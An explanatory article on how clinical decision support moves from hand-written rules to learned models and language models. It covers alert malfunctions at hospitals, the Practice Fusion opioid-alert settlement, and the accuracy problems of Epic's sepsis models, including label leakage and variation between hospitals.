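# Oversight failures when clinical decision support shifts from rules to learned models

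## How clinical decision support works and what learned models change

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician warnings, scores or advice about a particular patient. For instance, if a physician orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy to it, the software shows a warning before the order goes through. Other tools remind clinicians of overdue tests, suggest diagnoses or estimate the chance that a patient will get worse. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces the first systems to the 1970s, when they were slow to use, connected poorly to other hospital software and often remained academic projects. Decision support now commonly runs inside the electronic health record, the software hospital staff use to keep patient records and order drugs and tests.

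For most of that history, people wrote the logic by hand. They turned medical knowledge, often a recommendation from a clinical guideline, into explicit IF-THEN conditions, called rules. A growing share of decision support instead uses learned models, whose logic comes from an algorithm that searches past patients' records for patterns. The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health record software, makes the same distinction in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024). It calls tools that run on rules "evidence-based" and tools that run on relationships learned from data "predictive". These names can mislead, because a predictive tool may have more evidence behind it than a rule does.

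Usually, a vendor develops or sells the decision support software, and a hospital buys it, connects it to its own records and decides which alerts to switch on. A physician, or sometimes a nurse or pharmacist, receives the recommendation and decides what to do.

### The parts of a rule

Amiodarone, a drug that steadies an irregular heartbeat, commonly causes an underactive thyroid. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston therefore wanted every patient on the drug to have a yearly blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes the rule the hospital wrote for this purpose.

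The rule has four parts. The trigger is the event that starts it, here a clinician opening or changing the patient's chart. The data are the patient's medication list and laboratory results. The logic is one sentence: if the patient has taken amiodarone for at least a year and has had no TSH test within the last year, show the reminder. The message suggests that the clinician order the test.

Many rules also include a record of where they came from. *Knowledge-Based Query Construction Using the CDSS Knowledge Base for Efficient Evidence Retrieval* explains that Arden Syntax, an open standard for writing medical rules, has slots for the author, purpose and supporting citations as well as for the data, trigger, logic and action. The developers of a European system for patients with several chronic diseases named each rule after the guideline section behind it, and *Transforming evidence-based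 clinical guidelines into implementable clinical decision support services* lists rules called "Hypertension 1" and "COPD 1". Rules also tend to be short. According to *Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care*, most rules in a tool for German nursing homes use between two and ten facts about the resident, so a nurse could work through one on paper and get the same answer as the computer.

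Rule-based systems are limited because someone has to write a rule for every situation. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, added decision trees for some common conditions to its record software in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, alongside other quality work, adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. But Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that large gaps remained in history taking, diagnosis and patient management because the rules could not cover the variety of patients the clinics saw.

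### The parts of a learned risk score

A risk score is a number that ranks patients by their chance of some event. The most studied example in hospitals predicts sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but early sepsis is hard to tell from other illnesses. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe how Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the northeastern United States, set up the second version of a sepsis model from the vendor Epic Systems. They call the model perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

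The inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medications and procedures. The algorithm also needs a training label, meaning the right answer for each past patient. Here the label was whether the patient met Sepsis-3, a published definition that a computer can apply to the record. The definition requires signs of organ dysfunction around the time when clinicians suspected an infection, which the computer infers from their orders for cultures and antibiotics. The label therefore depends partly on what clinicians did, and a patient with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated would be labeled as not having it.

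The hospital group then trained the model on about 250,000 past encounters (visits or hospital stays). The algorithm built a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and combined them all to produce a score. The finished model gave every adult in the hospital a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The scores only ranked patients, so a patient with a 60 ranked above one with a 50 but did not necessarily have a 60% risk of sepsis.

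A hospital turns scores into alerts by picking a threshold. Mass General Brigham first ran the model without showing anyone the results, so Dutta and colleagues could work out what different thresholds would have done. A threshold of 9 would have flagged 21% of all encounters, including 82% of those with sepsis. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts and missed more cases. No guideline settles which threshold to use, and the choice depends on how many false alarms the staff can handle and how bad a missed case is.

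### How to measure a score's accuracy

One example can define four measures that are often used with risk scores. In this example, 41 of 1,000 hospital encounters involve sepsis. The model raises an alert in 60% of the encounters with sepsis and raises no alert in 83% of those without it.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| No alert | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

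Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 25 of 41, or about 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 796 of 959, or 83%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have or will develop the condition. Here it is 25 of 188, or 13%, so a physician who answers every alert will find sepsis in about one in eight flagged patients.

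These rates come from one hospital, at the University of Michigan. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Epic's second sepsis model there and in three other health systems. The 41 cases exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis before the model could produce a usable score.

The fourth measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.0. At Michigan the AUROC was 0.82, so the model would correctly order about 82% of the 39,319 possible pairs in the example.

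An AUROC of 0.82 and a positive predictive value of 13% sound like descriptions of two different models. The gap arises because sepsis is rare. Positive predictive value depends on incidence, the share of patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × incidence) ÷ [sensitivity × incidence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − incidence)]

Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 encounters involved sepsis, with the same sensitivity and specificity. The model would raise 12 true alerts and about 167 false ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to 7%. The AUROC would not change, because it compares pairs of patients and doesn't depend on how many there are of each kind. A hospital that knows only a model's AUROC therefore can't tell how many false alarms its staff will get. Accuracy is no better a guide, since software that never raised an alert would be correct in 980 of the 1,000 encounters.

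### The parts of a language model's advice

A large language model is a learned model that produces text in response to a written prompt. Penda Health moved from rules to a tool that uses one, called AI Consult. The tool is triggered much as a rule is, when the clinician finishes typing in certain fields of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on. The software then sends the model a prompt containing the notes from the visit so far, facts about Penda's clinics, a summary of the relevant guidelines, instructions and a few worked examples.

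The model returns a color, a reason for the color and an action to consider. Green appears as a checkmark and yellow as a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on. In every case, clinicians can accept, change or disregard the suggestion, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), who ran a randomized trial of the tool. They say a language model is attractive because it can work from ordinary notes, while rule-based tools in poorer countries have had rigid logic and required heavy data entry.

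Penda's staff had no numerical threshold to adjust, so they changed how often red alerts appeared by rewriting the prompt. They added examples so that missing vital signs would always trigger a red alert, and they relaxed the standard for an incomplete patient history after early tests produced too many red alerts. Penda used OpenAI's GPT-4o, but Korom and colleagues point out that the design lets a clinic swap in any other model. Although the prompt is as readable as any rule, staff cannot read how the model turns it into advice, and replacing the model can change that step even if the prompt stays the same.

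A language model may also change its wording or its advice when it gets the same question twice. How much this matters seems to vary. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, which compares ChatGPT with cancer specialists, concludes that standardized prompts appear essential for reproducible recommendations. But *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* found that one ChatGPT model gave highly reproducible estimates of a complication after bleeding around the brain. However, the model's reported confidence was not a reliable sign that it was right, so consistency and accuracy need separate tests.

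### The checks on a recommendation

Any of these tools can be wrong, and six checks catch the errors or deal with their consequences. Vendors and hospitals test the software before use. The clinician judges each recommendation. The hospital monitors the software once it is running, and staff report errors. Regulators set conditions for vendors and hospitals, and courts decide who pays when a patient is harmed. With rule-based tools, these checks could rely on four properties: readable logic, the same output for the same input, a named author and a cited guideline.

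Real rules do not always have all four. The Brigham's rule recognized amiodarone by an internal code number, and another of its rules relied on an outside service to identify drugs that prevent blood clots. Someone could read either rule and miss a fault in the code number or the service. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine malfunctions involving the route by which a patient takes a drug, often caused by a faulty list that the rule used.

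Some learned models are simple equations. The model in *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* calculates the probability of sepsis from blood pressure, temperature, age, heart rate and white blood cell count. Epic's first sepsis model was a logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum, but it was proprietary, so its simplicity was of limited help to outsiders.

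Testing before use relied on readable logic and repeatable output. To test the amiodarone rule, an analyst invents a patient who has taken the drug for 13 months without a TSH test. The text of the rule requires a reminder for this patient, and the reminder will appear again tomorrow if nothing changes. A learned risk score is also repeatable as long as nobody retrains it, but no text gives the correct score for an invented patient. Testers need thousands of real patients with known outcomes, and they get a set of rates like those in the table above. With a language model, they may also have to check that the same input gives the same output.

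Clinicians could judge a rule's advice by reading its logic and the guideline it cited. A physician who doubts the amiodarone reminder can look up two facts in the chart and read the guideline. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) explains that, under US law, decision support can fall outside medical device regulation only if, among other conditions, it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation. A sepsis score alone gives the physician nothing similar to look up. A language model does give reasons, and the physician can check any facts in them against the chart, but the reasons are also generated text, not a record of how the model arrived at its advice. With every kind of software, alert fatigue and automation bias weaken the clinician's review. People tend to pay less attention as irrelevant alerts pile up, and to give automated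 advice more weight than it deserves.

Monitoring relied mostly on the fact that a rule's logic is supposed to stay the same, so a sudden drop or spike in its alerts suggests that something has broken. At the Brigham, Wright and colleagues looked for odd patterns by plotting how often each of 201 alerts appeared over time. The same plot for a risk score is harder to interpret because the number of alerts also changes when sicker patients arrive. The count could also stay steady while the model's accuracy changes over time, a problem called drift, which the hospital can detect only by finding out what happened to the patients.

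Hospitals used to find faults mainly through error reports. In the same study, 24 of 29 chief medical information officers had learned of malfunctions from users. A report about a rule is useful because one wrong alert is often evidence of a defect, and an analyst can rerun the case and look for the condition that caused it. In the Michigan example, 163 of 188 alerts are false when the model is working normally, so one more false alert is almost no evidence of a defect.

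For rule-based tools, ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) requires certified health record software to support a bibliographic citation and the developer's identity. A learned model has no single guideline to cite, so regulators have asked instead for information such as the data behind it and the results of validation studies. However, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposes to drop the federal "model card" requirements that vendors give users this information.

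Liability relied on the same two properties. A court can compare a rule with the guideline it cites, and ask whether its author made a mistake and whether the physician had good reason to ignore it. More parties share the authorship of a learned model. For the sepsis score at Mass General Brigham, Epic chose the inputs and the design, and the hospital group trained the model on its own patients. In AI Consult, OpenAI supplied the language model and Penda developed the tool with its record vendor, but none of them wrote the specific advice that a clinician in Nairobi saw on the screen.

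## How rule-based alerts fail

A medically sound, correctly written rule can still fail because it depends on drug codes, laboratory results and other software, which people change for unrelated reasons. Wright and colleagues define a malfunction as any case where decision support doesn't work as its designers intended. They investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Because the hospital had written its own record software, they could read the source code, interview the developers and look up how often each alert had appeared. A hospital that buys its software from a vendor often can't do all of this.

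### Four malfunctions at one hospital

The amiodarone reminder recognized the drug by an internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Reminders continued for patients already taking amiodarone, whose records kept the old code, but not for patients who started later. Because the rule applied only after a year of treatment, the error had no visible effect for the first year. The number of reminders then slowly fell as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013 the reminder failed to appear for several test patients while one of the researchers was demonstrating the software. The team corrected the rule the next day.

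This discovery prompted the team to graph all the hospital's active alerts, and one stood out. Massachusetts requires regular lead tests for children, and the alert suggested a test for any child between 23 and 29 months old without a result from the past six months. Its firing rate dropped abruptly in 2009, and it then stopped until 2011, while similar alerts for other ages continued. The edit log that staff kept by hand showed no change to the rule since 2006. An automatic log showed edits, but a software fault made it impossible to work out their dates or order. The team restored old backup tapes and found that someone had added two conditions to the rule, one on gender and one on smoking status, without filling in which values to match. The software treated an unfilled condition as false, so the rule could not apply to any child. The researchers suspect that an analyst meant to edit a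 different rule. Someone later removed the conditions, again without recording the change.

The third malfunction came from an upgrade. While tidying the code that processed reminders, programmers added a command to stop variables in one part of the program from interfering with variables of the same name in another. They expected no effect on the reminders, but many appeared for the wrong patients, often several times. The chart of a healthy two-month-old boy showed reminders for mammograms, Pap smears and a cholesterol test.

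In the last case, a rule recommended antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin for patients with coronary artery disease who weren't already taking one. It relied on an outside service to identify which drugs were antiplatelets. After a server restart, a database fault caused the service to classify no drugs as antiplatelets, so the alert appeared for every patient with the disease, including those already on aspirin. Users complained almost immediately, but the teams involved had trouble finding the cause.

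| Alert | Duration | Estimated effect | How the hospital found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 missing alerts | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | 850 days | 176,708 missing alerts | Graphs of alert counts |
| All reminders, after the upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | User reports |
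| Antiplatelet drugs for coronary artery disease | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | User reports |

The researchers made these estimates by fitting a trend to the days when each alert worked, allowing for weekends and gradual growth, and comparing its predictions with the actual counts. They counted alerts, not patients, and one patient can set off the same alert several times in a visit, so the number of patients affected is probably much smaller, especially for the lead test.

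### How common malfunctions are

The four cases all came from the Brigham, which used homemade software, so the problem could have been local. To check, Wright and colleagues used a professional mailing list to survey chief medical information officers, the physicians responsible for hospital software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had seen at least one malfunction where they worked, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Upgrades and changed codes were the most common causes, each named by 18 respondents. No respondent was totally confident that their hospital's procedures would stop every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence. The sample was small and not representative, and people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to answer. The survey is still good evidence that malfunctions occur at other hospitals, though the 93% figure is not a reliable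 estimate of how many have them.

Wright, Ai and colleagues (2017) give a better picture of the causes in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, which draws on a larger collection of 68 cases from 14 US sites. Most of the sites used commercial software. They interviewed staff, asked for reports online, and searched alert counts and override comments for unnoticed faults.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
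|---|---|---|
| Mistake in building the rule | 14 | An analyst enters 10 instead of 16 as the minimum age for a screening test |
| Mistake in designing the rule | 11 | A rule for patients on heparin leaves out one type of heparin |
| New code or term | 10 | A new brand of a drug gets a code that the rule doesn't include |
| Defect in the record software | 10 | An import tool scrambles diagnosis codes |
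| Move between computer systems | 7 | Staff accidentally move an unfinished rule into the live system |
| New kind of value | 6 | The record starts storing weights in kilograms instead of pounds |
| Failure of an outside service | 4 | A drug classification service stops working |
| Other | 6 | Nobody switches on the flu vaccine reminder for the season |

In 37 of the 68 cases, the rule had been wrong since the day it went live. The other 31 rules worked at first and broke later. The researchers had too little information to classify the cases by their effect on patients, so these cases don't show how much harm malfunctions do.

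In 2016, Wright and colleagues found only two earlier reports of malfunctions in rule-based decision support, both more than 20 years old. By April 2022, 28 articles had described 130 malfunctions. The increase is probably due more to people looking for malfunctions than to rules breaking more often. Examining even one alert closely can reveal several malfunctions. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) describes eight in an alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure, mostly caused by mistakes in designing and building it.

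### Why missing alerts go unnoticed

A physician who sees a mammogram reminder for a baby boy immediately knows something is wrong, but a missing reminder is harder to notice because the screen looks the same as it does for a patient who doesn't need one. To notice the fault, the physician would have to remember that the patient is due for a test and that the software should have displayed a reminder. But hospitals install reminders because people forget these tests, and a physician who does remember may order the test without considering whether a reminder should have appeared.

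In one of the 68 cases, a hospital used an outside service to check whether scans were appropriate. A connection fault stopped the results from coming back, and alerts dropped from more than 1,000 a day to zero. The outage lasted four days and nobody complained. The hospital learned of it only because its software monitored the number of alerts.

Of the 68 malfunctions Wright and colleagues studied, 33 were alerts that appeared when they shouldn't have and 18 were alerts that failed to appear. The real share of missing alerts is probably higher, since users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions and are much more likely to report a wrong alert than a missing one. Even reports of wrong alerts may not reach a hospital's safety leaders or the software's developers. At the Brigham, users often knew about malfunctions that surprised both groups.

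### How hospitals find broken rules

A hospital can track an alert's firing rate, the number of times it appears in a given period, without waiting for anyone to complain. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, did this for 226 rules at Oregon Health and Science University, which used Epic's record software. An expert looked at graphs covering five years and picked out 21 suspicious patterns. Four were malfunctions that neither users nor analysts had noticed, eight had innocent explanations, and the team couldn't classify the other nine.

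One alert was supposed to appear when a clinician ordered enoxaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, without using the proper order form. The rule looked for a dummy drug entry that the hospital had created for this purpose. During routine maintenance, the pharmacy replaced the dummy entry on the drug list with the real one, and the alert went from appearing at least 60 times a month to fewer than 10. Another alert, for flu vaccination, was missing for two winters because nobody had switched it back on.

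Looking at hundreds of graphs takes a long time, so the researchers also tried control charts. A control chart plots each week's or month's count against the historical average and flags unusual patterns, such as a point more than three standard deviations from the average or eight points in a row on the same side of it. The charts worked for 154 of the 226 rules. They flagged 18 of the 19 suspicious patterns the expert had found among these rules, but also 44 rules the expert considered normal. Many of the expert's own picks were also harmless, so a hospital using control charts would probably have to investigate many false alarms.

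A more basic weakness of firing rates is that a rule that has always been wrong can have a steady rate. Override comments can catch these rules. When clinicians dismiss an alert, the software may let them type a reason, and some use the space to complain, but usually nobody reads the comments. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, checked such comments against patients' charts and the rules' logic at Partners HealthCare, the hospital group that included the Brigham. One alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients already taking one, carvedilol. Clinicians responded with comments such as "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". The software had filed carvedilol under a different drug class, which the rule didn't include.

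Of the 282 rules that showed an alert during the study, 120 had at least ten comments. The researchers classed 62 of these as broken and 13 as needing improvement, together 27% of the 282. One alert that contradicted a rule's stated logic was enough to class the rule as broken, so some broken rules may have worked well for most patients. But the researchers didn't examine the 162 rules with fewer comments, and they regard 27% as a minimum.

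A simple list of angry words and punctuation was used to identify "cranky" comments, which helped locate faulty rules. Among the 20 rules with the highest share of cranky comments, 16 had a problem, compared with about 12 in a random selection of 20. The number of comments alone did not help find faulty rules. The hospital group began sending its decision support team a daily email that listed every comment from the previous 24 hours and highlighted the cranky ones.

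A hospital can catch malfunctions before they reach anyone through regression testing, which means running all its rules on invented patients after an upgrade or edit and checking that each alert still appears when it should. This could have caught the lead-test error, which an analyst who tested only the rule meant to change would have missed. Wright and colleagues recommend testing in the live system and having someone other than the rule's author do it. But some hospitals forbid testing there, and some rebuild each rule by hand in the live system after testing it elsewhere, which creates new differences between the version they tested and the one they use.

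Testing accounted for only five of the 68 discoveries, but this understates its value. Good testing catches faults before launch, and the collection left out most of the faults that hospitals found and fixed at that stage.

### An alert that worked as written

All of these methods compare what a rule does with what its designers wanted, so they can't detect when the designers wanted the wrong thing.

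Practice Fusion supplied record software to tens of thousands of doctors' offices. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil cases, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The company admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker in exchange for using its software to influence prescriptions. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and it promoted the deal as a good return on investment. The drug maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. In a separate court document, the Department of Justice identified the drug maker as Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin.

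The alert appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and spring 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). A doctor could turn it into a treatment plan with one click. A control chart would not have flagged the alert as long as it kept appearing at its usual rate, and a regression test would have confirmed that it appeared for the patients its designers had chosen.

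Someone could have caught the problem with Practice Fusion's pain alerts by comparing them with medical guidelines. According to the criminal charges, the alerts were inconsistent with guidelines from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (Dorsey & Whitney, 2020). But citing a guideline would not have been enough protection. The government alleged that Practice Fusion let drug companies choose the guidelines behind sponsored alerts, set the criteria for showing them and sometimes write the text. The company settled the government's allegations about 13 other sponsorship deals without admitting liability. Under the criminal agreement, it had to get an independent organization's approval before using any sponsored alert again. This addresses the weakness because the review covers why an alert exists as well as how it works.

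### What carries over to learned models

A learned model uses the same medication codes, laboratory codes and data connections as a rule, so it is open to many of the same faults. New codes, new kinds of values and failed outside services caused 20 of the 68 malfunctions, and these problems can occur whether a person or an algorithm produced the logic. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* reports that models trained on diagnosis codes from before the coronavirus pandemic became less accurate when new codes arrived, an example of drift. A Danish team connected a model with 84 inputs to a hospital record to predict infections and treatment in patients with a type of leukemia. According to *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model*, important inputs were missing far more often than the team had expected.

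The same fault can look different in a learned model. Suppose a model predicts thyroid disease and uses amiodarone as one of its inputs. If the drug's code changes and nobody updates the connection, the model treats new patients on amiodarone as if they didn't take it. It still gives them scores, but the scores are too low. Some alerts disappear while others continue because of the patients' other risk factors, so the fault could be even harder to see than the gap in the Brigham's reminders.

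Hospitals can respond by monitoring the inputs as well as the alerts. In this example, a sudden fall in the share of patients recorded as taking amiodarone would point to the fault. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a similar approach for a model that predicts whether cancer patients will need emergency care within 30 days. The team tracked data quality and the model's behavior as "leading indicators", which can reveal a problem before the 30-day outcomes are known. Input monitoring also helps at launch. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* reports that some inputs to a model that predicts genetic test results had different distributions once it was running, even though the developers had carefully matched their historical data to the live record.

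Regression testing partly carries over to learned models. A hospital can save a set of patient records, run the model on them before and after an upgrade, and compare the scores. If a score changes when nobody meant to change the model, something in the software or the data connection has probably broken. But this comparison can't show whether the scores were right before the upgrade.

Override comments lose more of their value, because a comment that a patient doesn't look septic can be true even when the sepsis model is working normally. They are still useful for pointing out a wrong input, such as a laboratory result that the software missed, if the alert shows clinicians which inputs it used.

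If a learned model fails because a code has changed, an analyst can restore it by connecting the new code to the old input, which is about as easy as fixing the amiodarone rule. Mistakes in design are harder to fix. At Partners, a rule about potassium levels treated text entries, such as a note that the blood sample was damaged, as low or missing results. The team changed the rule to accept only numbers, and its alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. A learned model that gives poor scores to some group of patients because of a pattern in its training data may have no single condition to correct. The developers can change the inputs, the training label or the data and retrain it, but this can also change the scores of patients for whom the old model worked well, so they have to test the new one on everyone.

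## How learned risk scores fail, shown by sepsis alerts

Many hospitals once relied on a short rule-based checklist to detect sepsis. Epic Systems released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outside researchers showed that it worked poorly in some of them. The code ran as intended, and the problems came mostly from what the model had learned to predict and where hospitals used it. In 2022 Epic released a better model that each hospital can retrain on its own patients.

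### The checklist

The checklist comes from the criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS). A patient meets them with at least two of four signs: a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C, a heart rate above 90 beats a minute, more than 20 breaths a minute, or a white blood cell count below 4,000 or above 12,000 per microliter. A nurse who doubts a SIRS alert can check it against the chart in seconds.

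However, the criteria describe inflammation, which has many causes besides infection. Influenza, a broken leg or a recent operation can speed up the heart and breathing. Some hospitals therefore also require a sign of organ dysfunction, as the federal government does in SEP-1, its measure of how well hospitals treat sepsis. Even so, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that under similar criteria fewer than 20% of patients with an alert had sepsis. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that such alerts sometimes led to faster antibiotics or more blood tests but did not improve patients' outcomes. A model that weighs dozens of facts about a patient could in principle do better.

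### The first model in Michigan

Epic's first model was a regression with fixed weights, so the same inputs produced the same score in every hospital. The company built it from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their own medical center from December 2018 to October 2019, and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). About one in eight flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis.

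Many of the correct alerts were also of little use because clinicians were already treating the patient. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients it flagged. This ratio is probably a better guide to the model's value than the AUROC.

Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms and suit physicians and nurses better. This is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of sepsis cases. Michigan's threshold was already within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. With an AUROC of 0.63, no threshold would have given good results.

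### What the first model learned to predict

Epic and the Michigan team disagreed about the model's accuracy largely because they defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, describes two problems with the label Epic used in training. Epic identified patients with sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently. It also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis, although an alert is meant to find patients whose sepsis they haven't recognized. Singh thought Epic's calculations were accurate but that the company had measured the wrong thing.

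The inputs made this worse because they included antibiotics, which can cause what researchers call label leakage. Suppose a physician suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 2:00. If the order raises the score at 12:05, a researcher comparing the score with the formal definition will count a correct prediction made almost two hours early, even though the physician learned nothing from it.

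*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's apparent accuracy came from such predictions. The study used 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis hospitalizations, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected) before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

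| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the sepsis model's predictions were no better than guessing. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* concludes that the model "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology".

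That conclusion is probably too strong, since early predictions are harder for any model. At the first sign of treatment, the typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record, compared with 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. To separate the difficulty of early prediction from the effect of relying on clinicians' orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the Epic model's fall may therefore come from the difficulty of early prediction, and the rest from its reliance on what clinicians did. The method may also have understated both models' performance because it used each patient's highest score. A patient who was never treated could have days of scores, while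 one with sepsis might have only a few hours of them.

### Variation between hospitals

The Michigan results did not apply everywhere. In a network of nine hospitals, the first model's AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more patients with cancer. Very sick patients often have abnormal vital signs and laboratory results whether or not they have sepsis, so the model has less information to distinguish those with sepsis from those without it.

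*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined these nine results with the two Michigan studies and calculated an average AUROC of 0.65 for the first sepsis model. The average is a poor guide to the model's performance at a typical US hospital, because all the data came from one medical center and one network, and the two Michigan studies covered overlapping periods. The spread of results is more informative, since it shows that the vendor's range of 0.76 to 0.83 was too optimistic for all ten sites.

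Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, performed almost as well as in the company's own tests, with an average AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.80. But its End-of-Life Care Index, which predicts death within a year or so, averaged 0.76, compared with 0.89 in Epic's tests.

Epic responded that the studies mostly covered its first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt its current sepsis model to their own patients, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. It also said it already advises customers to test and customize its models locally. Epic is right about which sepsis model was studied, since all three sepsis studies in the meta-analysis tested the first version. But more than 100 health care organizations still used that version in August 2025, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals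 used the second, according to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues.

### The second model in four health systems

The second model uses the Sepsis-3 definition as its training label instead of billing codes. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, each of which had retrained the model on its own patients. At each site, they found the score cutoff that would catch 60% of sepsis cases, then compared the results.

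| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases excluded because they began in the first hour | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case of sepsis within the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

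The second model did better than the first on the same patients, at every site and every threshold. The first model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. The second model's AUROC was also close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, so the gap between the vendor's figures and independent ones had largely closed.

This direct comparison matters because the 2021 and 2026 studies are hard to compare. The 2021 study included only admitted patients, while the 2026 study also included emergency department visits. A model can easily rank a patient with sepsis above one with a sprained ankle, and many such pairs raise the AUROC. The second model showed this effect at Mass General Brigham, where Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 across all encounters but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

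The model's accuracy still differed between hospitals after local retraining. It was least accurate at Michigan and Oregon, which treat many complex cases and where sepsis more often begins during the hospital stay. It was more accurate at Emory and MetroHealth, where most cases began in the emergency department. Because each site had retrained the model, the study can't show how it performs without retraining.

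The threshold that caught the same share of cases was also much lower at Michigan (14) than at Emory (37). With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and with Michigan's, Emory would have had many more false alarms. Neither hospital would have seen anything wrong in the software, because both thresholds are valid settings.

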